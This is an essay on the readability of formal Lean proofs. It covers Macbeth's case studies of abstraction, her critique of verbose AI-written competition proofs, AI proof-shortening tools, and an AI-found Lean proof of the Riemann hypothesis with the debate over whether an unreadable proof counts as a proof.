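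*Formalized functional analysis with semilinear maps* (Dupuis, Lewis and Macbeth, 2022) replaces the real and complex versions of the Fréchet–Riesz theorem with a single statement about semilinear maps. A map f is *semilinear* if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = σ(c)f(x), where σ is a fixed map on the numbers that respects addition and multiplication. Such a map is linear if σ leaves every number unchanged, and conjugate-linear if σ is conjugation. Because a real number is its own conjugate, a statement that takes σ to be conjugation covers both versions of the theorem. The change added 45 lines to Mathlib and removed 79, and the proof was the same as the earlier proof of the real version.

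The generality made other things harder. Two conjugations cancel, so one conjugate-linear map followed by another is linear, but Lean does not automatically simplify "conjugation after conjugation" to the identity. The three had to build a mechanism that supplies the simplified form. The definition of a map also became longer, and they used notation to hide this from people who only wanted linear maps. The whole project added about 13,000 lines, much of it new mathematics. One new result concerned isocrystals, objects from number theory in which σ is neither of the two maps above. It took only 100 lines, apart from a difficult 550-line lemma and an extension to an existing library.

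This is better evidence of economy than the Lax–Milgram case because it compares the same library before and after the change. But it is weaker evidence that abstraction makes a proof easier to read, since the authors needed special notation to hide the general definition.

### Smooth vector bundles

A vector bundle attaches a vector space to every point of a curved space B. On a sphere, for example, each point has a plane of tangent vectors. Macbeth and van Doorn formalised smooth vector bundles in 2022–23. One of their theorems is that the attached spaces together form a smooth manifold E. This means that E has local coordinate systems, called charts, and that converting from one chart to another is smooth.

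Let H be the space where the coordinates of B take their values, and let F be a standard copy of the attached vector spaces. A *trivialisation* matches each point of E over a small patch of B with a pair (b, v), where b is in B and v is in F. A prose proof applies a chart φ of B to b, giving the point coordinates (φ(b), v) in H × F. It then checks that the conversions between these coordinate systems are smooth.

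The Lean proof treats the trivialisations themselves as charts, with values in B × F:

E → B × F → H × F

The first arrow stands for the trivialisations and the second for the charts of B. Each arrow means "is modelled on", and by a general theorem two modellings compose, so E is modelled on H × F. The proof shows that the resulting conversions are smooth by using *structure groupoids*, which are collections of permitted conversions. Gouëzel had developed their theory in Mathlib in 2019. Macbeth and van Doorn formulated a further theorem about how the conditions on conversions compose, and knew of no earlier version in the literature.

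Macbeth concedes that this "hierarchy of undigested abstractions" is more obscure than readers would accept in a prose proof. She still finds it elegant. It is also useful in practice, because the awkward work with functions defined on only part of a space comes up only when the author checks the conditions of the general theorems. A reader who wants to know why E is a manifold would probably do better with the prose proof, which shows the coordinates explicitly.

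The comparison is also less controlled than the one for Lax–Milgram. Macbeth found no published account that starts from the same definition, so she wrote the prose proof herself. She says her subject is how best to prove a fixed statement, and leaves aside how to organise a theory. Yet the Lean proof is neat largely because its authors followed Gouëzel's suggestion and chose a definition that fits structure groupoids.

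Mathlib's abstract definitions are obscure, but they have allowed some reuse. In *Higher order differential calculus in mathlib* (2025), Gouëzel explains that the library departs from textbook definitions because he wanted one theory for manifolds with edges, infinite-dimensional manifolds and manifolds over the p-adic numbers, an alternative to the real numbers. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (2026) reports that Mathlib's unified design significantly helped in combining different fields. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) also builds on the manifold and vector-bundle libraries, but the project had to add its own layer for tensors, connections and curvature.

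### Breaks in tone

Macbeth's main thesis is that formal writing removes the "tonal shifts" described in her lecture abstract, because the reader no longer has to leave the text to learn an abstraction from a reference book or run code on a computer. She takes her account of beauty from Montaño, who argued in 2012 that a proof's beauty depends on the experience of reading it, on the "quality of its storytelling". Montaño wanted to explain why mathematicians dislike computer-assisted proofs. Macbeth uses the same idea to defend such proofs, arguing that if formal writing can include more kinds of thinking without a break, its stories can be richer.

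The thesis fits computation better than abstraction. A reader can follow the Chebyshev proof without knowing how a Gröbner basis algorithm works, as long as they know what it can do. But a reader who meets "antilipschitz" for the first time has to stop and read a definition. Although the link makes the definition quick to find and the checking means that nobody has to verify the conditions, the reader is still interrupted. For Lax–Milgram this takes a minute, because the definition is one line. For vector bundles the reader has to learn several layers of theory, and this is the psychological obstacle that Macbeth says remains.

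Her cases establish that proofs in this style exist and that an experienced formaliser prefers them. They cannot show how many readers would agree with her, since she tested no readers. She calls her account necessarily subjective and notes that the cases come disproportionately from Mathlib, where she is a maintainer. She also wrote or co-wrote three of the five formal proofs.

Other formalisers report similar experiences. Georges Gonthier, who formalised the four-colour theorem in Coq, wrote that the work produced "new and rather elegant nuggets of mathematics". In the abstract for *Abstract Formalities*, a 2022 Fields Institute talk, Commelin attributes many of the benefits of formalisation to abstraction. Avigad, responding to Macbeth's lecture, agrees that formalisation encourages people to name and reuse ideas that were only implicit before. His examples include filters, which replace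 many separate definitions of a limit with one. He says that such discoveries often feel "both deep and trivial", but warns that too much uniformity in a library may be bad.

These accounts mostly explain how abstraction helps people who write formal proofs. For readers, Avigad relays Massot's point that in an ordinary text the author decides how much detail to show, while a formal library could let the reader decide. Massot's web pages already let a reader click on a step to see its justification. A similar page for Lax–Milgram could show the one-line proof first, with the argument about converging sequences available to expand for readers who don't know what an antilipschitz map is.

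## What Macbeth criticised in AI-written proofs

People wrote all five formal proofs in Macbeth's 2024 paper. Macbeth (2025) applied the same standard to AI systems in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk at ICERM on 27 April 2025. She imagined a near future in which a mathematician can have some lemmas proved at the push of a button. Lean would guarantee that the proofs were correct, but she asked whether the technology would impede our understanding of mathematics if the proofs were terrible to read.

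Her slides quoted an extreme version of this worry, which Kontorovich had described at the National Academies workshop in 2023. He imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a certain function is zero. The positions of those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. An AI proof would be the "Holy Grail", but in the "nightmare" it would be a million lines of incomprehensible code, and mathematicians would spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what it meant.

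### Steps that do no work

Macbeth took Lean proofs from recent articles and technical reports on AI and compared each with her own version. She did not name the systems because she was quoting mostly to criticise, and she praised the authors for publishing proofs when many did not. All seven problems came from competitions for school students. In some, the formal statement gave away the answer, which she called "easy mode". She chose the examples herself, so they don't show how common the faults were.

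In the first four, she mainly cut. One problem, from a 2021 American contest, gives the mean exam scores of two classes, 84 and 70, and the ratio of their sizes, 3 to 4, and asks for the overall mean. Her explanation of the shortened proof is a single sentence: once the denominators are gone, this is a linear equation. (The answer is 76.)

Another asks for 3x²y², where x and y are integers and

y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517.

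Someone solving this by hand would probably rewrite it as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 and go through the factors of 507. Macbeth instead finds a bound and then searches, as in the wallpaper proof. She notes only that y² ≤ 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and has the computer try every value. Only y = ±7 works, with x² = 4, which gives the answer 588.

The third problem, from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), is to solve the inequality √(3−x) − √(x+1) > 1/2. Macbeth's version has one intermediate observation, that √(x+1) < 7/4 − 2x, which comes from moving √(x+1) to the right and squaring both sides. Squaring again gives a quadratic inequality, and the solutions of the original inequality are −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8.

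Much of the AI-written text in these examples was irrelevant. Macbeth attributed this to the model, which she said "does not understand the full strength of the automation it is using". She named `linarith` and `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions by rewriting them with known facts. If `linarith` can prove the goal from an equation as it stands, a line that first rearranges the equation is unnecessary, and a reader who assumes that every line has a purpose will look for one that isn't there.

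### A better way to prove the same thing

Even a proof with no wasted steps can follow a poor plan. For the last three problems Macbeth offered alternative solutions instead of trimmed ones. Problem 4 from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

Her recipe has two steps: clear denominators, then use a Gröbner basis computation to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) is in the ideal generated by the known equations. To see why this works, write a for x² − 10x − 29. The denominators are then a, a − 16 and a − 40, and multiplying through by all three gives

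(a − 16)(a − 40) + a(a − 40) − 2a(a − 16) = −64(a − 10) = 0.

Since a − 10 is x² − 10x − 39, which factors as (x − 13)(x + 3), the goal is just −1/64 times the cleared equation. Because x is positive, x + 3 is not zero, and so x = 13. In Lean, `field_simp` clears denominators, and `polyrith` could find the multiplier. With `h` as the name of the cleared equation, the result is one line:

```
linear_combination (-1/64) * h
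```

The substitution of a is a convenience for people working by hand, and the formal proof can do without it.

A trigonometry problem from the 1991 AIME follows the same plan. It gives sec x + tan x = 22/7 and csc x + cot x = m/n, with m/n in lowest terms, and asks for m + n. Macbeth first notes that the trigonometric functions in the denominators are nonzero, then clears denominators and has the computer show that 15m/n − 29 is in the ideal, so m + n = 44. The first step is needed to rule out sin x = −1, cos x = 0 and m/n = −1, which satisfy all the cleared equations and sin² x + cos² x = 1.

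The last problem, from the 1983 IMO, is to prove that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

This is not obvious, because some of the terms can be negative. For sides 3, 4 and 5 they are −36, −80 and 150. Macbeth's proof starts from a different expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

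Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so the unsquared brackets are positive. The squares cannot be negative, so the sum cannot be negative either. Expanding the sum gives twice the expression in the problem. For the 3-4-5 triangle, the sum is 32 + 12 + 24 = 68, and the expression is −36 − 80 + 150 = 34.

The tactic for the first half of this argument is `positivity`, which Carneiro and Macbeth wrote in 2022. It proves that an expression is positive, nonnegative or nonzero by working up from its parts, using rules such as "a product of two positive numbers is positive". `linarith` can then do the expanding and halving.

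Macbeth described proofs of this kind as a few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. She said that for people this style is "hard to write but easy to read". The olympiad problem is an example. Anyone can check the proof in a few minutes, but the whole difficulty is finding the long expression, and nothing in the proof suggests how to do that.

### Why the systems wrote differently

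Macbeth tentatively suggested several causes. The systems' training rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, with no extra reward for short or clear ones. The tactics were fairly new. `polyrith` leaves only a `linear_combination` line in the code, so its name would not appear in the Lean code on which models train. People also rarely write in this style, so models would not have learned it from prose either.

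The first cause explains the useless steps better than it explains the poor plans. A system rewarded for every accepted proof should benefit from tactics that finish many goals at once, so gaps in the training data are a more likely reason that it didn't use them. The gap left by `polyrith` may now be closing, because the name of its successor, `grobner`, stays in the finished proof.

### Rewarding shorter proofs

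Macbeth thought AI systems might learn to trim the obvious excess with a little effort, and pointed to ImProver, which Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. ImProver uses a general-purpose language model to rewrite a proof that Lean has already accepted, to improve its score on a chosen measure, such as length. It also gives the model a record of what remains to be proved after each step.

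*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach could shorten proofs by people but did not work on the very long ones from the newest AI systems. One such system, Seed-Prover, solved the first problem of the 2025 IMO in 4,357 lines of Lean, which had sixteen times as many characters as the prose version. Gu and colleagues trained a small model to shorten such proofs. A simple program first deletes tactics that change nothing. The model then proposes shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the input for the next round. The model learned from its own successful rewrites, but only those that removed at least a fifth of a proof.

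After eight rounds, the average length of 194 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a standard collection of formal competition problems, had fallen from 334 tokens (small units of code) to 75. The average for 75 proofs of harder, university-level problems fell from 1,468 tokens to 811. The shorter proofs often ran faster too, with 28% running at least 1.5 times as fast.

Deleting a useless step makes a proof shorter and clearer, but other ways of shortening it can make it harder to follow. Gu and colleagues complain that AI proofs rely on "unnecessarily strong automation where a simple step would suffice". Macbeth's complaint was almost the opposite, that the systems used strong automation too little. Both can be right, because readers can learn more from the names of some automated tactics than from others. A reader who sees a call to `grobner` knows that the step is polynomial algebra, but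 one who sees a call to a general search tactic knows only that the search succeeded.

In *ImProver 2*, the sequel to *ImProver*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a model on three separate measures: fewer tactics, fewer lemmas cited by name, and more self-contained subproofs. They thank Macbeth in a footnote for suggesting the idea behind the second. That measure suits her general approach, since a reader may have to look up each named lemma, but a tactic such as `simp` can use many library facts without naming them.

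In Ahuja and colleagues' example for the first measure, the original proof treats the two directions of an equivalence separately and constructs the required objects in each. The model's version gives a list of facts to a simplifier and then calls a search tactic, `aesop`. This version is much shorter but no longer shows the construction. In the example for subproofs, a one-line proof becomes two subproofs and a conclusion, and the first subproof only restates the lemma that the original cited. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are proxies and that they have not tested them against the judgement of human reviewers.

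Other papers have since pursued different goals. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) reorganises machine-written proofs into modular parts. *OPAL* (2026) uses coding agents to improve proofs across whole libraries, and *Par for the Proof* (2026) uses them to compress proofs. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026), which works with a different proof assistant, focuses on how much a reader has to keep in mind. This goal is closer to Macbeth's concern than a low token count.

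### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was seventeen times as long as the one in Kontorovich's nightmare and came without a paper explaining it. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading the code at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than thirteen working years.

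The proof's correctness was settled within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

People still had to read the statement of the theorem. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had explained why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, checking the statement was easy because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

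Nobody yet understood the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself suspected that much of the code was padding. He first put the prose version at over 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he bet that most of them were unnecessary.

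He was right about the code, at least. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The readable edition is about four times as long, which is some of the best evidence so far that length is a poor measure of clarity.

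Several people have also begun to explain the argument in prose. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, valid throughout arbitrarily late ranges.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of a certain vertical line, the sums would have to break that limit.
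3. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left of the line, apart from some well-known ones that the hypothesis does not concern.

Stages 2 and 3 use well-understood methods, and almost all the difficulty is in stage 1. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hard estimate to thirteen statements in classical language but does not fully prove any of them. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

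Kontorovich was right that such a proof could arrive before anyone understood it, and his figure of a million lines was, if anything, too low. He did not mention that AI might also help people to shorten and explain the proof, and this work began within days. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

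### Does a proof need a reader?

Some mathematicians would not count the original code as a proof. A year earlier, Jordan Ellenberg had said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as one either, and added, as Cutts recounts, "I just don't care that that exists".

Tao takes a less drastic view in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture from that summer (Tao, 2026). He describes finding and checking a proof as only the first steps. Mathematicians then have to explain the result, absorb it into their own work and finally rebuild it in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up finding and checking much more than the later steps. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

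Tao's complaints about AI writing resemble Macbeth's. He finds that it spends too long on trivial points and too little time on the new ideas. He also objects that writing can be too smooth, a point she did not raise. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave some trace of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Macbeth's style partly helps, because a call to a standard algorithm marks a step as routine. But her proof of the 1983 olympiad problem is open to the same objection, because it presents the long expression with no sign that finding it was the hard part.

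Experienced formalisers have a more practical worry about whether anyone will use the code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team of people was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Shortening the code may not prevent this. Hales notes that pruning cut the company's later 24-dimensional proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, which is still a lot to maintain.

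Avigad and colleagues conclude that a bad formalisation of a known result is worse than none. Nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem, so a formal version was worth having only if it helped people do more mathematics. But until November nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and even unreadable code could settle that. People are also already building on the proof. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems that it had not yet formalised.
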